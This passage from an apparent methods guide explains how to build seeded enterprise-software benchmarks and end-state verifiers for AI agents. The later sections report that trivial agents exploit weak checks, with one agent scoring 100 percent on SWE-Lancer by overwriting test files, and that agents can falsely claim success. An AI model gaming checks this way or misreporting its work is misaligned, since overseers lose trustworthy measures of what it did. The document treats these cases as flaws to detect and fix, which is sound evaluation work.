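The third version is harder than the second but still fair, because the records show which invoice to pay. In the fourth, both invoices have a March date because of a seeding mistake. An agent that pays INV-240 has followed the request, but a verifier that expects INV-204 will record a false failure. An agent that stops and asks which invoice to pay also fails, although a manager might prefer that. If the company always pays the oldest invoice first, that rule has to appear in the request or in a document in the application.

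To catch this, the builder can write the request's conditions as a database query and require exactly one result. Gruenbaum and colleagues drop a question when two records tie for the answer. They also read each fact back through the agent's interface, and found a question that relied on an internal identifier no agent could see. The order of work matters too. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering over company documents, adds misleading emails only after the answers are final, and a language model then checks that the riskier emails don't change an answer.

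ERP-Bench offers the best evidence that benchmark builders can set task difficulty in advance. Its generator makes tasks harder by raising demand, tightening supply and adding manufacturing steps. The pass@5 of computer-use agents fell from 56.0 percent on easy tasks to 9.5 percent on hard ones. Agents that wrote code or used browser tools showed the same decline. The number of orders, suppliers and production steps predicted failure better than stock scarcity did, partly because the generator kept scarcity similar across difficulty levels.

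### World of Workflows: records that change by themselves

In most benchmarks, only the agent changes the seeded records. Gupta and colleagues built World of Workflows to study what happens when the application changes them too. They started with a free ServiceNow developer instance, which comes filled with mock data, and added workflows that the agent cannot see. Tool-calling agents work in the instance through 108 functions.

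The seeded data triggers the chain reactions. In the equipment example from the first section, the assignment is a trap only because the employee already holds several items and one of them requires a high clearance.

Domain experts wrote ten rules that a company might have, such as a limit of three active incidents per user and a ban on publishing flagged articles. They then designed sequences of ordinary actions that would break these rules through hidden side effects. A language model turned the sequences into task descriptions, which people checked. The ten templates have five variations each, making 50 tasks of about 13 actions each. The agent is given the rules but not the workflows.

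The benchmark reports two success rates. The first counts tasks in which the agent reached the goal. The second counts only those in which it also broke no rule:

success under constraints = (1/|U|) × Σ G(u) × (1 − V(u)).

Here U is the set of tasks. G(u) is 1 if the final database meets the goal of task u, or if the agent correctly reports that the task is impossible. V(u) is 1 if the run broke any rule. Each model ran once with only the functions' ordinary replies and once with a log of every database change.

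| Model | Goal reached, replies only | Goal reached and no rule broken, replies only | Goal reached, with log | Goal reached and no rule broken, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Without the log, most runs that reached the goal also broke a rule. A verifier that checked only the goal would have scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 32 percent instead of 4. The sevenfold improvement mentioned earlier was GPT-5.1's rise from one task to seven. Even with the log, the best model failed 70 percent of the tasks. Agents lost track of records that had changed several times, and none recognised the tasks that the rules made impossible.

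The other 184 tasks test understanding more directly. In 50 of them, the model reads a finished run and must name the broken rule and the action responsible. GPT-5.1 did this correctly in 4 percent of cases when given the replies and 42 percent when given the log. In another 67, the model predicts which log entries a series of actions will produce. On average, 18 to 22 percent of all entries in the predicted and real lists combined appeared in both. In the last 67, the model sees a set of changes and must work out which actions caused them. Models named the right function in about 80 percent of cases, but got the function and all its arguments right in 18 to 28 percent.

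These results show that hidden automation can make an agent fail when it otherwise does well, but not how often this happens at work. The experts built the sequences to cause violations, and the instructions required agents to follow the given order instead of taking a shortcut to the result. The sample is also small, at fifty tasks from ten templates, and the models date from 2025. As with SCUBA, the reset may be incomplete, because the cleanup program deletes only the data named in the task.

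### What invented companies leave out

Real records are untidy. *RAG-Driven Data Quality Governance for Enterprise ERP Systems* (2025) describes an organisation with more than 240,000 employee records, where staff found misfiled contractors, broken links between tables and conflicting entries for projects and locations. Era by Eon plants flaws in 3 percent of records and adds duplicate customers with misspelled names. When it builds tables from a list of questions, however, it keeps these flaws out of the columns that determine the answers. This keeps the answers certain, but an agent never has to decide which of two conflicting values to trust.

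A high realism score doesn't prove that the generated data is realistic. The average for 23 generated companies rose from 60.3 to 99.1 after Gruenbaum and colleagues improved their generator. But the generator and the scoring program use the same table of targets, so the score mainly measures whether the generator does what its builders intended. Three of the 13 targets are also estimates without a source.

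Most seeded data also lack a believable history. *SynthCorp* (2026), which describes a system for generating company data, criticises benchmarks that supply a single snapshot with no record of how it came about. In a real customer database, a salesperson may have entered "timing" as the reason for a lost deal even though the customer had complained about an outage.

Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, measured the effect of such contradictions and of unwritten rules. They compared 27 questions whose rules were all stated with eight that depended on a hidden fact, such as a discount promised only on a recorded call. With code, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 25 of the 27 ordinary questions correctly but was right in 6 of 24 runs on the eight others. The best agent, built on Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 18 of 24 runs on those eight.

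Agents had the most trouble with look-alike records. One question asked which of several renewal offers a customer had signed, and only one offer was still valid on the signing date. Another required the agent to notice that an old project had stopped changing and a new one had replaced it. The 12 agents answered these two questions correctly in one of 72 runs. The strongest agents made few searches on them and never expressed uncertainty. These results come from one generated company, and nobody has measured how well people would do.

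In most benchmarks, nobody else edits records while the agent works, either. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a browser on records that changed during the run. In one task, the application moved a clinic session after the agent had looked up its location but before the agent booked it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts without further information, in 2 with a reminder that linked to the original record, and in 15 when the new location was displayed.

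The same model approved insurance claims correctly in all ten attempts after a policy limit changed, even without a reminder. That task mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted the agent to check again. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded once in ten attempts at the same task, and nine times when the page displayed the current policy. The record changed in every condition that Kadu and colleagues compared, so their results don't measure how much a static benchmark overstates an agent's ability.

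On balance, these omissions probably make scores too high as a guide to real work. Clean records, static data and complete instructions all remove sources of error, and Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that ERP-Bench's requests are more explicit than many real ones. Other features may lower scores. A benchmark may contain far more look-alike records than a normal database, and the agent starts without the knowledge of the company's habits that an employee has had months to learn. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that giving the agent a written guide to those habits might remove much of the difficulty. None of these studies ran the same tasks on real and invented company records, so the size of the bias is unknown.

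### Public tasks and training data

Publishing a benchmark lets others repeat the results, but it can also make later results less reliable. ERP-Bench's public release, for example, includes the reference solutions and verifiers as well as the requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines contamination as exposure to evaluation material before testing and lists several routes: public tasks can enter a model's training data, a fine-tuning set or a prompt library, and developers can repeatedly adjust an agent against the same tasks.

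Dong and colleagues warn that an agent with web access may even find the material during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between finding information about the benchmark, finding the text behind a question and finding the answer. A simulated application without an internet connection prevents this, but it doesn't affect what the model learned before the test.

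Developers can search their own training data for overlap with benchmark tasks. *AssetForge* (2026), a method for creating training tasks for business agents, compares two sets of 6,000 training records with the 600 public tasks of AutomationBench. It found no overlap in five tests, which covered identical requests, matching starting data and checks, shared record numbers, similar wording and similar meaning. The comparison covers only those two sets, so it can't rule out that the tasks were in the underlying language model's original training data.

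Builders can also make leaked material less useful. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) starts from real code changes and business situations but rewrites each as a new, informal request, so that a search won't find the original text. Generated companies can be changed more thoroughly, because a new seed produces new customers and new answers.

However, a task keeps its pattern when the company is generated from a new seed. Gruenbaum and colleagues generated their company a second time and compared the two versions of the question about the promised discount. The customer was different, but of the three values in the answer, only the number of months changed, from 10 to 13. The discount was still 15 percent and still started in December 2023. The sentence that reveals the promise is also identical in every company, so a model could learn to look for it. New seeds therefore protect against memorised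 answers much better than against training on the same templates.

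## Writing the end-state check

Once the records and the request exist, the builder has to define success precisely enough for a program to test it against the stored data.

### Why messages and tool calls are not enough

In one run from ThinkingBox, whose agents use tools instead of a screen, a customer asked an insurance company for more time to pay $210. The agent confirmed her identity, moved the due date to 15 October, closed the support ticket and told her about the extension. None of these steps produced an error. But the company allowed customers at her level only two payment arrangements in twelve months, and her account history showed she had already used both. Li and colleagues could detect the mistake because the stored count of arrangements had risen to three.

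Li and colleagues also measured how often failed runs look successful. They applied three simpler tests to the 79,853 runs that failed the benchmark's checks, out of 121,680 runs by 12 models.

| Simpler test | Failed runs that pass it | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends cleanly, with a final message that declares the work done and asks no question | 67,763 | 84.86% |
| The run ends cleanly and includes a call that changes data | 64,586 | 80.88% |
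| As above, and the last tool response contains no explicit error | 53,697 | 67.24% |

A verifier that passed every run with a clean ending and a data-changing call would therefore have wrongly passed 64,586 runs, 53 percent of the whole sample. These tests are deliberately weak, and a careful reader of the full trajectory would notice more. The count also depends on the benchmark's verdicts, some of which may be wrong.

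In the stored data, a field held the wrong value in 77.61 percent of the failed runs, an expected change was missing in 25.36 percent, and the agent had made an extra change in 43.30 percent. These categories overlap. An agent that pays the wrong invoice, for example, omits one payment and adds another. We therefore can't tell from the 43.30 percent figure how many runs failed only because of an extra change.

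Comparing the agent's tool calls with an expected list has the opposite weakness, because it can fail an agent that did the task correctly. One agent may find a customer by name and another by invoice number. Pysklo and colleagues consider such matching brittle for this reason, and add that making the expected calls doesn't guarantee the intended change. A screen agent has even more routes, since it can reach a payment form through a menu, a search box or a link on the invoice. But some tasks require steps in a certain order or forbid a particular step, and checking these takes evidence besides the end state.

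### Queries for expected records

The least strict kind of verifier queries the database for records that should exist after a correct run. Mo and colleagues generate such queries automatically for EntWorld's screen-based tasks. A program reads the structure of the application's database, and a language model suggests links between tables where the database doesn't state them. The program tests each link with a trial query and keeps it only if the query returns matching rows. The model then writes a task template and its SQL query, and the program fills in values from existing records.

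For tasks that create, update or delete a record, the program also runs the SQL on the seeded database, confirms that it affects at least one row, and undoes the change. This check, like replaying a reference solution, shows that the SQL runs but not that it matches the request.

Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, had specialists write the queries by hand. Their 1,150 tasks for tool-calling agents cover eight areas, including human resources, IT support and email. In one task, the agent must attach a help article to a support case and email the customer a proposed solution. Company policy requires the label "suggested" for any article that the agent finds through an automated search. One of the checks, slightly shortened, is this query:

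```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM case_knowledge
WHERE case_id = 644
  AND knowledge_id = 1
  AND used_as = 'suggested';
```

One query counts the links between case 644 and article 1 that have the required label. In the published example, the agent attached the right article but labelled it "resolution", so the query found nothing. Another query checks for an email to the customer's address. The request doesn't contain that address, so the agent has to find it by following the case record to a contact and then to a user account. The agent didn't do this, and that check failed too.

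A task in EnterpriseOps-Gym has 5.3 such conditions on average and as many as 44. Some of them test whether the agent respected permissions or damaged the links between tables. Malay and colleagues found, for instance, that agents sometimes created a human resources topic without first looking up its category. The new record pointed to a category that didn't exist, an error that a query for the topic's name alone would have missed.

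Queries are easy to read, and they work even when the builder can see only part of the data, as in SCUBA's Salesforce accounts. But each query checks only what its writer thought of. If no query checks the customers table, an agent can overwrite every phone number in it and still pass.

### Comparison with a goal state

A builder can instead, as in τ-bench, compare the agent's result with a goal state, which is the database as it should look after a correct run. Builders usually produce the goal state by running the reference solution on a fresh copy of the seeded data, as Liu and colleagues do for OfficePrism.

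ThinkingBox first compares hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the data. If any value differs, the hashes almost certainly differ too. It then lists the differences field by field, so the builder can see whether a record is missing, wrong or extra. According to Li and colleagues, this comparison rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

Some goal-state comparisons are less strict. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state and doesn't detect changes elsewhere, while Li and colleagues say it partly checks for side effects. Readers therefore need to know which tables and fields a comparison covers, as well as the name of the method.

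Comparing the whole database treats every difference as an error, but two correct runs may give a new payment different identifiers or timestamps. The builder has to remove these values from both databases before comparing them.

### A full state diff

Agent-Diff, which tests agents that write code to call APIs, makes these exceptions explicit. Pysklo and colleagues save each table before and after the run and sort the differences into three lists:

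added = T_after \ T_before

deleted = T_before \ T_after

modified = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

The backslash means "in the first table but not in the second", and pk is the primary key, a unique identifier for each record. A modified record is a pair of the old version x and the new version x′, which have the same key but different contents. To keep the lists separate, a program has to subtract by primary key. If it compared whole rows, an invoice with a new balance would appear as a deleted row and an added row as well as a modification.

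The builder then writes assertions about the diff. Each assertion specifies the type of change, the table, the conditions on the fields and the number of records that should match. The builder also lists fields to ignore, such as `updated_at`, which the application changes whenever someone saves a record. Every change in the diff must either match an assertion or affect only ignored fields; otherwise it counts as a side effect.

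Let A(τ) be the assertions for task τ, and let ΔS be the diff. The value sat(a, ΔS) is 1 if assertion a holds and 0 if it doesn't, while clean(τ) is 1 if the run has no side effects and 0 if it has any. The pass rule is

Pass(τ) = clean(τ) × 1[sat(a, ΔS) = 1 for every a in A(τ)],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Agent-Diff also gives each task a score,

s(τ) = clean(τ) × Σ sat(a, ΔS),

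which adds up the satisfied assertions. The maximum is the number of assertions in the task. Because clean(τ) multiplies the whole sum, a single side effect reduces the score to zero, however much of the work the agent completed. The overall score divides the points earned on all tasks by the points available, so tasks with more assertions count for more.

This strictness makes the check harder to write, because the builder must account for every change the application makes on its own. There may be many such changes in a system like the ServiceNow installation with more than 4,000 automatic rules. A full diff also needs access to all the tables, which a vendor's sandbox rarely provides.

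### The complete check for the invoice task

The task from the first section is to record a payment of $1,200 against invoice INV-204 and close ticket T-77. Suppose the customer is C-31, and the database also contains an unrelated customer, C-58. These are the relevant rows after the reset:

| Table | Record | Contents before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | INV-204 | Customer C-31, balance 1,200.00, status "open" |
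| Invoices | INV-240 | Customer C-31, balance 1,200.00, status "open" |
| Payments | None for either invoice | |
| Tickets | T-77 | Customer C-31, status "open" |
| Customers | C-31 and C-58 | Names, addresses and phone numbers |

A correct run produces this diff:

| Type of change | Table | Required contents | Number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Payments | Invoice INV-204, customer C-31, amount 1,200.00, currency USD, status "posted" | 1 |
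| Modified | Invoices | INV-204: balance from 1,200.00 to 0.00, status from "open" to "paid" | 1 |
| Modified | Tickets | T-77: status from "open" to "closed" | 1 |

The verifier ignores the new payment's identifier and creation time, the `updated_at` field on the invoice and the ticket, and the ticket's closing time. The run passes if the diff contains all three changes and nothing else. INV-240 and C-58 don't need separate checks, because any change to them would be an unexpected entry in the diff.

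Written with Agent-Diff's four fields, the first assertion looks like this:

```text
diff_type: added
entity: payments
where: invoice_id = "INV-204", customer_id = "C-31",
       amount = 1200.00, currency = "USD", status = "posted"
expected_count: 1
```

Conditions on an added record need particular care, because a field that the builder leaves out can hold any value without failing the check. If the company has two bank accounts and the assertion doesn't specify which one, a payment into the wrong account will pass.

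A real accounting tool would probably also write ledger entries for the payment, and the expected diff should include them. The easiest way to find such changes is to run the reference solution and sort everything in its diff into work the task requires, automatic consequences and noise. The builder shouldn't just copy the diff into the verifier, because any mistake in the reference solution would then become a requirement. Leaving the application idle for the length of a normal run also helps identify noise, because the agent can't have caused any change that appears during that time.

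Agent-Diff's rules would give four possible runs these results:

| What the agent does | Assertions that hold | Side effect | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays INV-204 and closes T-77 | 3 of 3 | No | 3 | Pass |
| Only closes T-77 | 1 of 3 | No | 1 | Fail |
| Pays INV-240 and closes T-77 | 1 of 3 | Yes | 0 | Fail |
| Does the whole task and changes C-58's phone number | 3 of 3 | Yes | 0 | Fail |

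An agent that only closes the ticket scores higher than one that finishes the job but damages an unrelated record. This is reasonable for accounting work, because a missing payment is often easier to notice and repair than a silent change to another customer's record.

Two mistakes show how the designs differ. In one run, the agent presses "Save" twice and records two payments on INV-204. The application keeps the surplus as credit, so the invoice balance is still zero. In another run, the agent completes the task but also changes C-58's phone number.

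| Design | Catches the duplicate payment | Catches the edit to C-58 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for expected records | Only if a query requires exactly one payment | Only if the builder wrote a query about C-58 |
| Goal state covering only INV-204, its payments and T-77 | Yes | No |
| Goal state covering the whole database | Yes | Yes |
| Full state diff | Yes | Yes |

The duplicate payment is easier to anticipate than the edit to C-58, which nothing in the task suggests. Requiring a count of exactly one catches the duplicate, but a query that counts only the payments on INV-204 would miss a second payment on INV-240. A builder who relies on queries can reduce the risk of missing such changes by adding a few broad queries, such as a count of all new payments and a comparison of the whole customers table before and after the run. With enough of these, the verifier starts to resemble a full diff.

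### Values that differ for harmless reasons

Strict comparison works only if the verifier separates harmless differences from mistakes. The most common harmless difference is in record identifiers. The reference solution may create payment PAY-901, while an equally good run creates PAY-902 because the agent started a payment, cancelled it and began again. The verifier should therefore match new records by their contents rather than by identifier.

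But other tables may refer to the new identifier. If a ledger entry contains PAY-902, the verifier has to look up that payment and confirm that it belongs to INV-204. Ignoring the identifier in both tables would let the verifier accept a ledger entry that points to the wrong payment. If the application keeps the abandoned first payment as a row with the status "cancelled", a full diff will report that row as a side effect, and the builder must decide whether the company would object to it.

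The list of ignored fields should usually include timestamps, but not dates that carry business meaning. In the insurance example, the new due date was the main point of the request. Ignoring `updated_at` in named tables is therefore safer than ignoring every field that contains a date.

A simulated clock is another option. The goal state that Li and colleagues give for one ThinkingBox ticket includes an update time of 13:00:10 on 1 October 2025. Requiring an exact time is fair only if the clock doesn't depend on the number of steps the agent takes. Otherwise an agent that makes one extra lookup will save a different time and may fail for that alone.

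The check also needs an exact rule for money. Suppose an order has three items at $9.95 each, with 8 percent tax. The total tax is $2.40 if the application rounds the tax on each item and $2.39 if it rounds once at the end. The verifier should follow the application's rounding method and compare whole cents. A tolerance of 1 percent would accept a payment of $1,188 on the $1,200 invoice.

Text fields vary more, so a verifier can usually ignore capitalization and extra spaces in a company name and compare only the digits of a phone number. It should compare status codes and invoice numbers exactly. Agent-Diff's assertions can require a field either to equal the expected text or to contain it. The second option suits a calendar title but not an invoice number, because a check for "INV-204" would also accept "INV-2040".

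### Values that look right and are wrong

Some differences matter even though a person reading the record might not notice them. In OfficePrism's email task, for example, an agent stored the text "False" instead of the logical value false. Liu and colleagues explain that the application treats any non-empty text as true. The agent quoted the returned record and its update time as proof of success.

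A verifier that converted both values to text before comparing them would have missed the agent's mistake. Verifiers need to compare types as well as values, at least for fields that switch something on or off. Many databases would reject or convert the text, but OfficePrism's environment keeps its records in memory and stored the value as the agent sent it. The problem is less likely with screen agents, because a checkbox normally sends the correct type.

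Unsaved choices are more of a problem for screen agents. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on single parts of a web page, such as date pickers and tables. In one of its 2,910 tasks, the page shows three similar tables, for orders, invoices and payouts. The agent must filter the invoices to show late payments in euros and press that table's own "Apply" button. It fails if it selects the right filters but doesn't apply them, or if it filters the wrong table.

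Guan and colleagues check the committed state, meaning the state after the agent has confirmed its choices. When an application keeps unsaved work only in the browser, a database check does this automatically because the work never reaches the tables. But many business applications save drafts as ordinary rows. A draft payment on INV-204 may have the right customer, invoice and amount but no effect on the company's accounts, so the worked check requires the status "posted".

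In ComponentBench, a success banner appears and ends the run as soon as the page reaches the required state. This is practical for a task of two or three steps. In a longer business task, the verifier should wait until the agent has stopped before checking the state, because the agent may still undo its work or change another record.

Even then, the application may not have finished updating its data. An accounting tool might save the payment immediately and update the invoice a few seconds later in a background job. A verifier that reads the tables too early will find an unpaid invoice and record a false failure. In a system with hidden workflows, an early check can also record a false success if it reads the correct value before an automatic rule changes it.

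The verifier can wait until the application's job queue is empty before checking the end state. Without access to the queue, it can read the tables repeatedly until two readings agree, though it may still miss a job that starts late. The wait should have a time limit. If the tables are still changing when it expires, the harness should mark the run for inspection instead of counting it against the agent.

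### When several results are acceptable

Many benchmark builders avoid this problem by choosing tasks with a single correct result. EnterpriseOps-Gym allows different routes but only one final state. Li and colleagues likewise exclude workflows with several defensible outcomes. This makes the verifier simpler and its verdicts clearer, but it excludes some ordinary office work. For example, a manager who asks for a meeting next week, or for someone in billing to take a ticket, may be happy with any of several results.

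One solution is to prepare several goal states and accept a match with any of them. This becomes impractical when the choices are independent. If any of four employees can take the ticket and any of five meeting times is suitable, there are already 20 correct databases.

When a task has several correct end states, checking conditions works better than comparing against one expected state. The verifier can require that a ticket's new owner belongs to the billing team, or that a meeting falls in a free slot. If a customer may pay $1,200 in instalments, the verifier can add up the new payments on the invoice instead of requiring a single payment. It must then catch duplicates another way, for example by requiring the total to equal $1,200.

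A full diff can include these conditions too. The builder lists the changes that may vary and the limits on each, and every other change remains forbidden. The looser the conditions, the more carefully the builder has to consider what else they allow. For example, a rule that accepts any owner in the billing team would also accept an employee who left last month, unless the verifier checks that the account is active.

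### What stored data cannot show

Sometimes the agent should leave the database unchanged. EnterpriseOps-Gym includes 30 tasks that an agent can't complete properly, for instance because an employee's account is inactive or a policy forbids the request. Malay and colleagues use about ten checks per task to detect unwanted changes. But an agent that crashes on its first step also leaves the database unchanged, so the verifier also needs the agent's reply to tell a sensible refusal from a crash.

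When an OfficePrism task asks a question and requires no changes to the records, the database check confirms only that the records stayed the same, and a language model judges whether the agent gave the expected answer. Across the benchmark's 124 set-ups, the median pass rate was 82.6 percent for the database check alone and 67.9 percent for the database and reply checks together.

Stored data also don't show whether the agent described its work honestly. Of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, 477 have no check on the agent's reply, so an agent can make the right change, tell the customer something false and still pass. Li and colleagues accept this limitation because a language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same reply, which would make the main score less stable.

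The other 30 tasks also have a requirement that can't be checked in the database, such as not revealing a hotel's confidential classification. For these, GPT-5.4-mini answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the agent's final response. The agent must pass both checks, so a wrong booking fails the task however convincing the response is.

OfficePrism applies a similar limit to text that agents write into records. In 104 of its 420 tasks, the reference solution writes free text in Chinese. An exact comparison would fail nearly every agent, since two people rarely word an out-of-office message identically. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude 24 named text fields from the database comparison. A language model then checks only the written text. It rejects invented facts, missing text, the wrong intention and wording that leaves unclear which item the text concerns, but allows differences in style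 and detail.

OfficePrism uses a separate judge to grade the agent's answer. The judge receives the expected result and must return a decision on each point. If a decision is missing or unreadable, the program counts that point as failed. This keeps these errors from counting as passes, but it can also fail a correct run, so the builder should log these cases separately.

Mo and colleagues give a good reason not to use language models for the rest of the verdict. A model that reads a message or looks at a screenshot can't tell whether the database saved the change. In the invoice task, ordinary code should check whether the payment exists and whether T-77 is closed. If the task also asks for a message to the customer, a language model can use those facts to judge whether the message states them correctly. Code can also check the message for something as simple as an invoice number.

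Some actions leave no trace in the end state, such as opening a confidential salary record, or deleting a customer and restoring the same record before the agent finishes. Other actions normally happen outside the database, but the builder can record them there. EnterpriseOps-Gym stores outgoing messages in a notifications table, so a query can check their recipient and type. A simulated payment service or printer could keep a similar table, which would let the verifier detect a second bank transfer by counting rows.

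## Testing the check before using it

The builder can't know that the verifier for the invoice task works until they have tested it on runs whose correct verdict they already know. It is best to do this before testing any agents, because a verifier error would later look like a weak or strong performance by the agent.

### Two conditions for a meaningful pass

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. A score measures skill only when both hold. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the verifier returns a pass if and only if the agent did the task.

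A broken task violates the first condition, and a false pass or a false failure violates the second.

Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won conference awards, and examined ten of them closely. Seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second. All ten had gaps in how they reported results, and only one gave the score of a trivial agent for comparison. Half of the ten test software engineering, so these counts don't estimate how common the problems are in benchmarks for business software.

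The checklist has three requirements for verifiers that compare states. The verifier should accept every state that a correct run could produce. It should check the records that ought to stay the same as well as those that ought to change. The goal should be complex enough that an agent can't reach it with a trivial action. WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, failed the second requirement, so an agent could do extra damage in either benchmark and still pass the task. τ-bench failed the third.

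### The agent that did nothing

Zhu and colleagues ran an agent on τ-bench that stopped immediately, without calling a tool or writing a reply. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed about 35 percent of the airline tasks. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so it looks perfectly reliable when measured by pass^k, which stays at 38 percent on the airline tasks for every k.

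In one of these tasks, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. A good agent looks up the booking, finds that the ticket is non-refundable and refuses. Refusing writes nothing to the database, so the goal state is the same as the starting state. An agent that does nothing therefore passes the database check too. τ-bench can also require certain text in the agent's reply, but these tasks required none.

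Another trivial strategy, printing the whole database, worked where the required text was very short, such as "4". An agent that did this passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks.

The problem persisted in τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the verifiers of 146 airline and banking tasks. The reference solution leaves the database unchanged in 24 of the airline tasks, and in 23 of those, a run that did nothing received full marks.

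Deleting tasks that call for a refusal would remove a useful skill from the benchmark, because employees have to refuse some requests. A better option is to have the agent record its refusal in the data. Suppose a colleague paid INV-204 last week. The request could include an instruction to enter a reason code on ticket T-77 if the agent can't record a payment, and the goal state would then differ from the starting state. If the data must stay untouched, the verifier has to check the agent's reply instead.

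An agent that refuses everything could still pass these tasks. The builder can pair each task that calls for a refusal with an almost identical request that the agent should carry out, such as one for a refundable ticket. An agent that always refuses then fails one task in each pair. Its score, like the idle agent's, is a useful baseline to publish next to the real results.

### Testing the invoice verifier

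The builder can test the check on runs whose correct verdict is known in advance, such as one where the agent does nothing. Zhang and colleagues also use the reference solution, harmless variations of it, and near misses, which fall just short of a correct run. The table shows these tests for the invoice task, along with a human review of real runs.

| Test | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals | What the test misses |
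|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the reference solution | Pass | A broken task, a failed reset or a check that is too strict | A mistake that the solution and the verifier share |
| Do nothing | Fail | Starting data that already meet the goal | Any error in judging real work |
| Pay INV-240 and close T-77 | Fail | No check links the payment to INV-204 | Errors in other fields, such as the bank account |
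| Pay INV-204 twice and close T-77 | Fail | The verifier requires at least one payment, not exactly one | Duplicates in tables that it doesn't read |
| Leave the payment as a draft and close T-77 | Fail | The verifier accepts unfinished work | A payment that the agent posts and then reverses |
| Close T-77 without paying | Fail | The verifier accepts part of the task | A payment without closing the ticket |
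| Use a different valid route | Pass | A check that depends on the route or on a record's identifier | Routes that nobody tried |
| Have people relabel real runs | Same as the human label | Errors that nobody predicted | Rare errors, and those that people also overlook |

The reference solution should run through the user interface with the agent's own login. If a script wrote the payment directly into the database, the replay would succeed even if the agent lacked permission to save a payment. Zhang and colleagues also repeat their tests three times and require the same verdicts each time, which can expose a verifier that sometimes reads the database tables too early.

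Near misses deserve the most effort. A program can generate many of them by removing one step from the reference solution or changing one value slightly. On τ²-bench, the verifiers for 89 of the 146 tasks judged every test run correctly. Another 33 verifiers rejected the run that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss. On average, these 33 caught only 53 percent of a task's near misses. A builder who tested only the reference solution and an idle agent would have thought they were sound.

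Zhang and colleagues found a similar error in *Agents' Last Exam*, another benchmark they audited. One verifier compared five totals from a data-processing task but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to an output that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". The payment on INV-240 is the same kind of mistake, because it leaves the customer's total debt correct.

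Some generated near misses are actually correct. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 deliberately damaged solutions. Zhang and colleagues reviewed these 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement, while the other 10 exposed a gap in the tests. In the invoice task, removing a step that opens the customer's page would not change the result. Someone therefore has to examine each near miss that passes before changing the verifier.

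A near miss can be rejected even when one of the checks doesn't work. Zhang and colleagues delete one check at a time and see whether any test run now gets the wrong verdict. Suppose the builder deletes the condition that the payment's status must be "posted". The draft payment still fails because it leaves the balance of INV-204 at $1,200, which the invoice check catches. The draft run therefore doesn't test the status condition.

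The duplicate payment is a better test of the condition that requires exactly one payment. If the builder deletes that condition, the duplicate passes, unless the application stores the surplus in a separate record.

The builder can test the status condition alone by changing only the status field to "draft" in the saved end state of a correct run. Editing saved states is quick, so the builder can do the same for every required field in turn, and add an unrelated change such as a new phone number for customer C-58. Some of these edited states could never occur in the real application, so wrong verdicts on them are less urgent to fix.

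Completing the task by other valid routes tests for the opposite error, where the check rejects correct work. The builder might find INV-204 through the search box, close the ticket before recording the payment, or start a payment, cancel it and begin again. On τ²-bench, no verifier rejected a harmless variation, but the variations included changes as small as an extra lookup, which doesn't alter the database.

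In a stricter version of this test, someone who hasn't seen the solution does the task. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised programming benchmark, engineers released a repaired task only after a new solution, written from the instruction alone, had passed the hidden tests. For the invoice task, a colleague could do the work after reading only the request. If the verifier then fails the colleague over the wording of a memo, either the request omits a requirement or the verifier checks for something unnecessary.

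The agent must also be unable to access the answers or the verifier. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without solving any task, by overwriting the test files.

### Comparing verdicts with human judgement

Test runs written in advance cover only the errors the builder anticipated. To find others, people have to read what real agents did and compare their own verdicts with the verifier's.

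*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmarks' own rules with expert judgments on 1,302 runs of web agents. The experts agreed with 83.8 percent of the passes the rules gave (the verifier's precision). The rules passed only 55.9 percent of the runs that the experts considered successful (the verifier's recall).

Precision was better on WorkArena, an enterprise software benchmark. It was 100 percent, so the experts found no false passes. On WorkArena++ it was 83.3 percent, though this figure may be based on few runs, because agents at that time rarely completed its tasks. Precision doesn't measure false failures, but the audit of 150 failed runs described in the first section found no wrong verdicts among its 24 WorkArena runs. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that verifiers that read business records can be accurate.

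Human labels contain errors too. The experts agreed with each other on 89.3 percent of runs, so their errors may explain part of the gap between their labels and the rules. A reviewer who sees only screenshots could miss a second payment. Builders should therefore give reviewers both the state diff and the trajectory, and have two people label each run independently.

Reviewers also need a rule for conflicting evidence. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) ranks the application's stored state and task records first, followed by screenshots, the results of actions and the agent's final answer. The model's own notes come last and never override what happened in the application. Its reviewers changed a failure to a pass only when the run clearly met the requirements, and they recorded their reason each time. They didn't check runs marked as passes, so their corrections could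 only raise scores.

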